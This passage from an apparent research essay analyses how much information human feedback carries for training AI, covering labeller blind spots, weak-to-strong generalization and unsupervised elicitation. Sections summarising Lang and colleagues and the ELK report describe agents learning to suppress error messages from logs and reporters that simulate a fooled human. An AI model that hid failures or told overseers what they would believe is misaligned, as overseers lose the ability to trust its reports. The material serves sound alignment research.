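Δ is the difference in quality that the labeller would find after full consideration. β ≥ 0 is the attention she gives to this comparison, and η is any tendency unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first answer.

If β and η are both zero, her label is a coin flip. It has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no choice, and carries no information about Δ. For small β, the information in a label is approximately

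$$I(\Delta;\text{label}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

in natural units, which one divides by ln 2 to get bits. Suppose that η is zero and Δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A label then carries 0.16 bits at β = 1 but only 0.0018 bits at β = 0.1, while its entropy is 1 bit in both cases. A tenth of the attention gives about a ninetieth of the information.

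The number of labels rises accordingly. To tell whether Δ is +δ or −δ with an error probability of at most α, any method needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels. For δ = 1 and an error probability of 5%, that is 4 labels at β = 1, 324 at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. At β = 0, no number is enough.

Xing extends this to whole reward functions. With M equally likely candidates,

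$$P(\text{wrong candidate}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t + \ln 2}{\ln M}$$

where d_t limits how well label t can distinguish any two candidates, and is roughly proportional to β² when the differences are small. Here the reward function stays the same from label to label, so the information adds up, unlike in the bound from *The Alignment Bottleneck*. A thousand labels at β = 0.1 are worth about ten at β = 1, and buying more careful labels can be cheaper than buying more labels.

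These calculations assume that β and η are known. When they are unknown, the comparisons reveal only the total η + βΔ. If 60% of people prefer an answer, it may be slightly better and everyone looked closely, much better and few looked closely, or no better but listed first. Xing proves that if η can take any value for each pair, every possible set of rewards fits the observed choices equally well, so the reward is non-identifiable. More labels of the same kind only make the estimate of the total more precise.

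Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People narrowly favour A over B and A over C, with log-odds of ε for each pair, but favour B over C with log-odds of 5ε. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C has to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which would be 6ε, but people's votes put it at only ε. The scores can't match all three comparisons, and for small ε the best compromise gives B a score of 10ε/3, A a score of 8ε/3 and C zero. More votes only bring the model closer to this wrong order. Counting the votes for each pair would recover the right order from the same labels, so the loss here comes from the scoring model.

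Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, provide some evidence of such inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could produce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce 4.2% or more (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, at about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the result weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that mixing votes from different people and prompts could also cause the cyclic variation, so this is weak evidence for the attention model in particular.

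Response times can recover some of the information that choices leave out. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is very different from judging answers, but annotation platforms typically record response times already, and these could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that people struggled to see. Response times are unlikely to expose the hidden bugs, because those patches look sound to the labeller, who has no reason to spend longer on them.

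## Errors the labeller cannot see

No number of labels will reveal the bugs the labeller misses, because she gives the same verdicts whether the developers want patches with no bugs or only patches with no bugs that she would find. The bugs she misses count as errors only under the first standard.

A target f is non-identifiable when some other target f′ would produce the same distribution of labels. With P_f for the distribution of everything the learner receives when the target is f, this means

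$$P_f = P_{f'} \quad\text{and}\quad \delta = P\big(f(X)\neq f'(X)\big) > 0$$

The condition on δ, which is 0.1 in the example, excludes rules that differ only on patches that never come up. Each candidate target also comes with a description of how the labeller turns it into labels, such as "she misses bugs that only appear under heavy load".

A lower bound on the error follows quickly. The data have the same distribution under both targets, so a learner of any size, with any training method, ends up with the same distribution of trained models under both. Verdicts are either good or bad, so wherever the two targets differ, a trained model ĥ agrees with one and contradicts the other. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

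$$P(\hat h \neq f) + P(\hat h \neq f') \ge \delta$$

and for at least one of the targets the expected error is δ/2 or more. That is 5% of all patches in the example, however many labels the learner has.

This is a worst-case bound, since it applies to whichever target the learner handles less well. Bounding the average error requires a prior over the two targets. If the developers want bug-free patches with probability π and the weaker standard otherwise, the average error is at least δ·min(π, 1 − π), which is 5% at π = 0.5 and 1% at π = 0.9. Under either bound, a learner that happens to favour the correct target can still have no error.

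These errors accumulate when a learner has to keep making decisions. Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated decisions whose feedback may not reveal the loss from each choice. In this theory, a game is "hopeless" if no available action yields the feedback needed to tell which choice is better. Regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule, then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the patches, the worst-case regret is at least 50 mistakes after 1,000 decisions and 50,000 after a million. The game would no longer be hopeless if the learner had an action that yielded the missing feedback, such as running the patch under load.

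Ordinary training favours the rule that agrees best with the labels, which amounts to assuming that the labeller has no blind spot. "No bugs" contradicts 260 of her 1,000 labels on average, while "no bugs that she would find" contradicts only 200. Training therefore favours the weaker standard, and does so more reliably with more data. The two rules tie only if the developers leave the hidden bugs out of the training set, in which case each contradicts 180 of the remaining 900 labels.

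### Separating values from mistakes

A learner could allow for blind spots and try to infer, from the verdicts alone, both what the labeller values and how she goes wrong. Write her behaviour as b = p(R), where R is what she values and p is the procedure, sound or faulty, by which she turns values into verdicts. Many pairs of p and R give the same b, and for any R, some p leads to the verdicts she gives. She could give the same verdicts if she values bug-free code but overlooks some bugs, if she values exactly the patches she tends to pass and judges them perfectly, or if she values the patches she tends to reject and gets nearly everything backwards.

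A preference for simple explanations does not settle which pair is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Any pair that explains her verdicts on the patches contains enough information to generate them, so it can't be much shorter than their shortest description. The pair in which she values exactly what she passes needs little more than that description. The realistic pair, which describes bug-free code and her oversights separately, therefore can't be much shorter and may well be longer.

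The learner therefore needs an assumption about how people judge, which it can't get from the labels. It could assume that the labeller judges sensibly given her beliefs, and model only those beliefs.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this assumption achieves. In one example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. The human evaluator sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can run the command in a way that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers this log to one with an error, and training rewards the agent for hiding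 errors.

In the model, she sees an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the events s behind it, and compares expected returns:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')\big]\Big)$$

G is the true return, the total value of a sequence of events s, and (BG)(o) is the average of G under the labeller's beliefs when she observes o. β measures how consistently she chooses the option that looks better. Standard training ignores the difference between o and s. When events fully determine observations, training on unlimited comparisons recovers how good each outcome looks to her, and the agent then maximises that.

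Lang and colleagues study agents trained on feedback from a labeller who sees only part of what they do. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy that looks better to her than the optimal one but is actually worse, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that the agent looks better to her than the optimal policy would, and she overestimates it by more. Overjustification means that the agent accepts a real loss so that she underestimates it less than she would the optimal policy. For example, an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library, and prints a long log that the user would rather not see, to prove that the installation worked.

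Standard training fails here partly because it uses the wrong model of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues next suppose that the learner knows her beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ then fits all her choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where c is a constant. The set ker B contains the changes to the return that average out to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. The set im Γ contains the return functions that come from adding up a reward for each state the agent passes through. Their overlap is the ambiguity that remains after unlimited feedback.

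A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent left errors visible. Her choices then determine only a weighted average of two returns, one for installing with errors visible and one for installing with errors suppressed. If that average is 5, both returns could be 5, but the first could also be 4 and the second 14, because 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. A learner that infers 4 and 14 has an incentive to hide errors, even though it models her beliefs perfectly.

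Partial observation doesn't always leave such a gap. In the NumPy example, the returns of different outcomes share the same underlying rewards, so the overlap contains only zero and the comparisons determine G up to a constant. In four small simulated settings, standard training never found the best action, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of those three, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

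They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ from person to person and may not cover every detail of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is about that problem.

### Knowing where the errors are

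Developers who can't model the labeller's beliefs may still know which cases she judges badly. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate what this knowledge is worth. The setting has two possible worlds that differ only on a subset of contexts with share α, where the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. On that subset, the labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. After n labels, according to the paper, the worst-case expected shortfall satisfies

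$$\Delta_n \ge \frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where γ is the cost of acting as if in the wrong world. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. Despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", the formula limits how fast a learner can improve and does not imply a permanent floor.

Gaikwad then gives the learner a flag that marks the biased contexts. By the paper's calculation, the learner can reduce the shortfall to η by drawing, on average,

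$$Q = \frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

contexts and taking a majority vote over the flagged ones. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and η at a hundredth of γ, that is about 260 contexts, of which only 26 need labels. For small ε, both formulas scale as 1/(αε²), so the flag doesn't change how the number of contexts grows. It mainly saves the cost of labelling contexts that have no bearing on the question.

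But the hidden bugs show that the channel Gaikwad defines does not support these sample sizes. They match the definition exactly, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The labeller calls patches with hidden bugs "good" 80% of the time, whichever standard the developers want. She is therefore right 20% of the time if they want bug-free patches and 80% of the time if they want the weaker standard. Her labels are identical in the two cases, so a majority vote over flagged patches can't tell them apart. The formula would put the bound at about 0.000006 after 100 labels, but the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.05 for any number of labels.

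The sample sizes would be right if the labels were more likely to favour the truly better action in both worlds. The errors would then be random, and a majority vote removes random errors anyway. The paper describes simulations but reports no results from them that might have revealed the problem.

A flag can still be useful for systematic errors if the learner uses it for more than counting votes. If developers know that the labeller is wrong more often than right on the flagged patches, they can reverse her majority verdict. If they know only that she is unreliable there, they can send those patches to someone else. Gaikwad considers a version in which the learner passes uncertain cases to a human and incurs a penalty for doing so. Both corrections depend on information that her labels don't contain.

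### What a test can certify

A blind spot also limits what the labeller can learn by testing a finished model. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes every agent, human or machine, by its partition, which divides possible inputs into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. Anything the agent computes from what it perceives, including a verdict, must be the same for every input in a group.

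Passing every test can show that a model distinguishes at least as much as the evaluator does, but not that it distinguishes no more. If a model confuses two inputs that the evaluator can distinguish, and no single answer is acceptable for both, it will fail on one of them when the evaluator tries both. But a model that draws all of the evaluator's distinctions and some more can ignore the extra ones and behave exactly like a model that draws only the evaluator's.

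Mahran contrasts his limit, which applies at any capability gap, with work that estimates how oversight deteriorates as the gap widens. A sharper evaluator raises the level of discrimination that a pass certifies, but questioning the model harder doesn't. Adding another evaluator helps only if the new one can distinguish some pair of inputs that all the existing evaluators confuse. If a strong model copies a weaker one exactly, no evaluator, however sharp, can tell them apart by their behaviour.

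The theorems prove only that suitable behaviour exists, not that a model could compute it or has enough information about the evaluator to do so. An evaluator can also distinguish inputs without understanding them. Under Mahran's definition, a labeller who can copy out patches word for word distinguishes all of them, even if she misses every bug. The theory therefore fits better when the evaluator sees only an ambiguous log than when she can see the faulty code.

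### When the labels leave the choice open

A model that recognises hidden bugs but gives the verdicts the labeller would give is a human simulator, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the term. The paper's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. If the actions include putting a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor has to take this into account to forecast the video correctly. The developers want a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on answers from people who have watched the video and seen the actions.

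Two reporters fit this training data. The direct translator derives its answer from the predictor's internal representation of events, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If the training set contains only cases that people judge correctly, both have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them, just as the weaker standard fits the labeller's verdicts better than "no bugs" does.

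Better labels help distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that simulates a human viewer, but they don't fully separate the two. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person tamper with the camera and then label the result, since that person knows what happened even if other viewers don't. They also consider giving people AI assistants that extend their understanding. Either measure exposes a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the procedure can produce still matches the labels, and it gives wrong answers about tampering that even this person wouldn't recognise.

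Christiano and colleagues conclude that something other than the data has to favour the direct translator. This could be a regulariser, which is a penalty added during training, or an inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well. The same point is the main reply to the non-identifiability results. Those results prove that the labels can't distinguish between two targets, but a trained model still follows one rule or another, and its bias may well lead it to the right one. Lang and colleagues allow for this by stating their limit for learners "without further assumptions or inductive biases".

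Scale could push this bias in either direction. The complexity of the human simulator depends on how people reason, which doesn't change when the predictor grows. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's internal account, which may become more complicated as the predictor gets larger and its concepts less familiar. A preference for simple rules could then favour the translator in small models and the simulator in large ones. A preference for fast computation might instead favour the translator as models grow, since it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the human's view separately. Christiano and colleagues describe cases where this saving in computation is too small to matter, but they can't rule out a training set that would make it decisive.

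The Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes some that start from a pair of worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Other proposals penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly. This can penalise the honest reporter too if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because inserting "not" is a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning.

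These counterexamples only have to be conceivable, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. A penalty that fails their standard might still work on every model anyone actually trains, so we need experiments to find out which rule real models learn.

Even a favourable result would be hard to confirm with the same labeller. On new patches with the same mix of bugs, a model that has learned "no bugs" matches 74% of her labels, while one that has learned her blind spot matches 80%. Developers who chose the model that matched more of her labels would discard the correct one.

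## What a pretrained model knows before any label arrives

When two rules fit the labels equally well, which one a language model ends up following depends largely on what it learned before the labeller gave her first verdict. The inequality for rules assumed that the learner had no other source of information about f\*. Write W for the weights that pretraining produces, and Xⁿ and Sⁿ for the n patches and their labels. The inequality then becomes

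$$I(f^*;\Theta\mid X^n) \;\le\; I(f^*;W\mid X^n) + I(f^*;S^n\mid W,X^n)$$

The first term on the right is what pretraining reveals about the rule the developers want, and the second is what the labels add once the learner has W. The bottleneck theorem assumes that the first term is zero. For code it almost certainly isn't, because the developers want code that works, and so do most people who write, review and complain about code.

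### Selecting and teaching

A learner that starts with no assumptions has to get the whole rule from labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts on 1,000 patches, so identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits, and those bits don't help the learner predict the verdict on the next patch. If pretraining narrows the plausible rules to M, the labels only have to select one of them, which takes about log₂ M bits, or 10 bits for the 1,024 rules in the earlier example.

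The concepts needn't be equally likely. If the pretrained model gives the right one probability p, selecting it takes about log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for a concept with probability one half and about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million concept. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by treating the pretrained model as a prior. A set of answers with high joint probability under this prior has a short description, so a learner should need less outside evidence to adopt it.

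Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, base their hope of supervising very capable models on this distinction. They argue that if a model can write complicated code, it should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to draw out what the model already knows. For the patches, the prior could even favour the right rule, since "free of bugs" is a much more common idea than "free of bugs that this particular labeller would find".

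### Whether pretraining text belongs to the human channel

Rodriguez Dominguez lists "curated text" as a form of human supervision, along with labels and rankings. On that view, pretraining is more human supervision, since people wrote most of the text. The signal in the theorem then becomes everything that millions of people wrote down, rather than one labeller's verdicts. A floor exists only if all of that text together fails to determine the target, which a blind spot in one labeller doesn't establish.

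Text also contains facts that its authors didn't understand. A user whose program crashes may paste the log into a bug report without knowing the cause, but the log still records the error and how busy the machine was. A model that reads thousands of such logs, together with the changes that fixed the crashes, could learn which code fails under load even if none of the users knew.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of knowledge that few readers have. The task was to tell which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was by the man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. A pretrained Llama model reached 80.5% after training on correct labels, and 79.7% after training on labels it had generated itself. The blog posts contained evidence of how men and women write, though the bloggers did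 not set out to document it. The posts come from a public collection from 2006, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether they were in Llama's pretraining data.

The best case for the opposing view comes from computer vision. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that training without labels still involves human supervision, because people choose the data and the training objective. People photographing a tiger put it in the middle of the picture, and an image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. Some methods depend on such habits. DINO, a family of vision models trained without labels, performs better with more pictures centred on one object but worse when the extra pictures are more generic. Objectives also carry human assumptions. Training a model to ignore left–right flips is sensible for most objects but harmful for road signs, where a flip can reverse the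 meaning.

Lao is right that unlabelled data isn't free of human influence, and a model can inherit gaps from what people chose to photograph or write about. But the bottleneck claim requires that those choices remove the information about the target. Photographers who centre the tiger remove information about where tigers usually stand, but not about their stripes. Lao also grants that some useful regularities come from geometry, motion or physical interaction and shouldn't count as human bias. So the premise that everything passes through the labeller is false for pretrained models. The weaker premise that everything passes through people is true only in a sense that doesn't imply a floor.

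### Strong students with weak supervisors

Whether a model uses what it knows when the labels contradict it is a separate matter. Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in the role of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these weak labels, and another copy of it on correct labels to see what it could do at best. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

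$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In nearly every setting the student did better than its supervisor, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Burns and colleagues named this result weak-to-strong generalization.

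| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the labels |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
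| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the answers first, without the preferences |

On the language benchmarks, the confidence term raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. No method worked as well for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human feedback. Training on the answers first added about 10 to 20 percentage points to recovery there. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

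A student can get a positive score without overcoming a blind spot. In the patch example, a student that learns the labeller's usual verdicts perfectly, including her mistakes on hidden bugs, reaches 90% accuracy, compared with her 74%. It recovers 62% of the gap just by averaging out her random errors. The supervisors in Burns and colleagues' study don't make random errors like hers, and a student that fitted their labels perfectly would recover nothing. But a small model's oddest mistakes may be so hard to predict that they affect a student much as random errors would. Consistent with this, students in the study's early experiments generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

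A student model keeps this knowledge even when it learns from wrong labels. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Across several language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model that had first trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right concept easier to read from the activations, though the probes still needed correct labels to find it.

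### When a student corrects its teacher

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two ways a student model can do better than its labels. The model can override wrong labels or extend the labelled pattern to cases the labels don't cover. Both depend on which cases the model treats as similar.

Suppose the labeller's opinions, without the flips, are scored 1 for good and 0 for bad. A pretrained student can tell sound patches from faulty ones, including those whose faults she misses, but it gives all faulty patches the same score. She passes 100 of the 400 faulty patches, so the score that best fits her opinions is 0.25. With a cut-off at 0.5, the student rejects all 400 and makes no mistakes. Beyond her labels, it needs only its better concept of a bug to correct her blind spot. This works as long as she catches more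 of the faulty patches than she misses.

For squared error there is a general result behind this. Let t be the teacher's scores and s the student's. Suppose that the student picks the closest fit to t from a set of functions that contains the target and is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(t-f^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]$$

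The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. For the patches, the teacher's error is 0.1, the disagreement is 0.075 and the student's error is 0.025. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to differences between probability distributions, again under certain assumptions. For classification, it finds that the main limits are the training objective and the weak model's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its success rate). It also advises against training the strong model too long on the weak labels.

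### How a larger model can do worse

The inequality guarantees no gain for a student that can reproduce its teacher's opinions exactly, because the two don't disagree. If the student in the last example could also tell hidden bugs from visible ones, it could fit the teacher's opinions perfectly by passing the hidden bugs, and its error on the target would rise from 0.025 back to 0.1.

More labels can do damage in the same way. Suppose a pretrained model initially rates "no bugs" as 1,024 times as likely as "no bugs that she would find", a head start of 10 bits, and assumes that each label has a 20% chance of being flipped at random. The correct rule contradicts 60 more of her 1,000 labels than the weaker rule does, and each extra contradiction counts against it by 2 bits. The labels therefore favour the weaker rule by 0.12 bits each on average, which cancels the head start after about 83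 labels. A model that allowed for a blind spot would keep its head start, because her labels would be equally likely under both rules.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor.

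However, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. They suggest that other models' errors are hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data are limited, but they don't expect the same of human errors. Pretraining on human text trains a model to predict what people will say, including when they are mistaken, but doesn't train it to predict what a small model gets wrong. The human simulator might therefore be an easy rule for a future model to learn.

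They also question their results because the pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form, written out by people who could do them. Knowledge that a model worked out for itself may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise vision models that had trained without labels, and these models still did much better than AlexNet. But humans can classify images well, so this doesn't show whether the result would hold for superhuman knowledge.

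### Training without the labeller

If the labels mostly serve to select a concept, perhaps one can do without them. Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a few random labels and searches for a complete set that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set D is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

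The sum measures how well the model θ can predict each label from all the others, and 𝓘(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked correct. Without 𝓘(D), the search could give every example the same label. The model then trains on the highest-scoring labels.

This reached 77.0% accuracy on maths solutions, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human preference labels.

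The model's apparent win over human supervision on Alpaca may only mean that it predicted the majority opinion better than a noisy individual does. Each training label there came from one person, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. The blog posts are better evidence that self-generated labels can exceed human judgement, because their correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

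Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model that used only self-generated labels and one with a reward model that used production-grade human labels. A third reward model scored the two about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels are of higher quality for maths and code.

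The researchers then designed a task that the method couldn't solve. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance. Nothing in pretraining could reveal this person's taste, so the information had to come from the person. A few dozen labels would probably have been enough. People also give the method some guidance through the question they choose, such as which answer is "more helpful, harmless, and honest". For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the optimisation step as unsupervised but the whole training pipeline as semi-supervised.

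A pretrained model can know a concept, yet unsupervised methods can still elicit a more prominent one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every unsupervised method they tried produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the truth. On maths problems, accuracy with most methods dropped by over 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

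Another test by Canavan and colleagues resembles the search for rare bugs. The model had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. No method that used those examples scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an easy and unrelated task, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. They did not run Internal Coherence Maximization, but they included a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They warn that failures like these can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

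### Human judgement spent on the training data

A middle course is to let the model propose answers and the labeller choose among them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two ways of using such choices when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. Most of its experiments used small language models in place of unreliable humans.

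Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations produced a model that outperformed its supervisor, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but fell well short of its potential. Direct preference optimisation then added little or nothing. When comparisons are unreliable, this method needs a strong penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, or the model learns to exploit the supervisor's errors. But the same penalty prevents the large changes needed to undo what the model learned from the bad demonstrations.

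Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, corrects the demonstrations instead of the model. They split the demonstrations in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the other half. They do this because a model tends to repeat mistakes from its own training examples. The supervisor keeps whichever of the old and new answers looks better, with a cap on how many answers may change per round. A fresh model then trains on the revised set. The method did better than preference optimisation on maths, database queries and safe instruction-following.

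The result also held with people working under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method. That choice carried at most one bit of information, but it added a complete, correct explanation to the training data.

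Performance fell when Ye and colleagues accepted new answers without asking the supervisor to compare them. The comparisons also have to be right more often than wrong, and a labeller who can't see the hidden bugs has no basis for choosing between a sound patch and one that fails under load. Their human study doesn't test labellers in that position. Its results most resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still recognise a good answer when they had no time to write one. Ye and colleagues tested only direct preference optimisation, so a pipeline with an explicit reward model might do better.

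### What model-generated labels can add

Rodriguez Dominguez holds that model-generated signals can reduce noise but "do not introduce fundamentally new information" about the target. His own formula for combined supervision contains a term that decides the matter:

$$I(Y^*;S_M \mid S_H)$$

S_H is the human signal and S_M is the model's. The term is zero if the model computes its labels from the human ones alone, as when a reward model trained from scratch on the labeller's verdicts labels new patches for a second model. It can be positive if the model has learned from anything else. Suppose a pretrained model flags 50 of the 100 hidden bugs with no false alarms. Its flags then supply 0.16 of the 0.414 bits per patch missing from the labeller's noiseless verdicts. For a learner that also reads the patches, the matching term is the information W carries about f\* given the patches and labels.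 The claim therefore holds for models that have learned only from the labeller, but not in general.

His experiments also blur the distinction. The "auxiliary" signal is meant to supply information from outside the human channel, but on real preference data it is the score of TinyLlama, a small pretrained language model. Adding it raised the smallest reward model's accuracy from 39.9% to 45.8%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing on pairs, so they are poor evidence for any theory.

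New information from a model judge can still be unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that model judges make systematic errors of their own, such as favouring an answer because of its position. According to the paper, most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections. The paper instead builds the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection into the estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

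Measuring such errors takes human labels, which limits the savings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in a paper that *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites, put the limit in their title: a language model as judge "won't beat twice the data". A standard calculation shows where a factor of two can come from. Suppose developers want to estimate a model's accuracy. People check n answers, and a judge checks those and a very large number of others. The n shared answers reveal how far off the judge is, and with the best possible correction the variance of the estimate is

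$$\frac{A(1-A)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where A is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Now let the questions have yes-or-no answers, and let the judge be right exactly as often as the model. The most useful judge of this kind catches all of the model's mistakes, and makes its own by rejecting correct answers. Then ρ² = 1 − 1/(2A), so the developers need a share 1/(2A) of the human checks they would need without a judge. With both at 90%, that is 556 checks instead of 1,000, and the share falls towards one half as both approach perfection. A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more, but the developers of the strongest model may not have one.

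## Whether computation can add information

The data-processing inequality assumes an observer with unlimited time. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so a signal that fully determines the target counts as fully informative, however long the target takes to work out. Such an observer has already drawn every conclusion the signal supports, so she learns nothing new by processing it further. Real models and labellers haven't drawn all those conclusions, so computation can help them a great deal.

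### Reading an encrypted message

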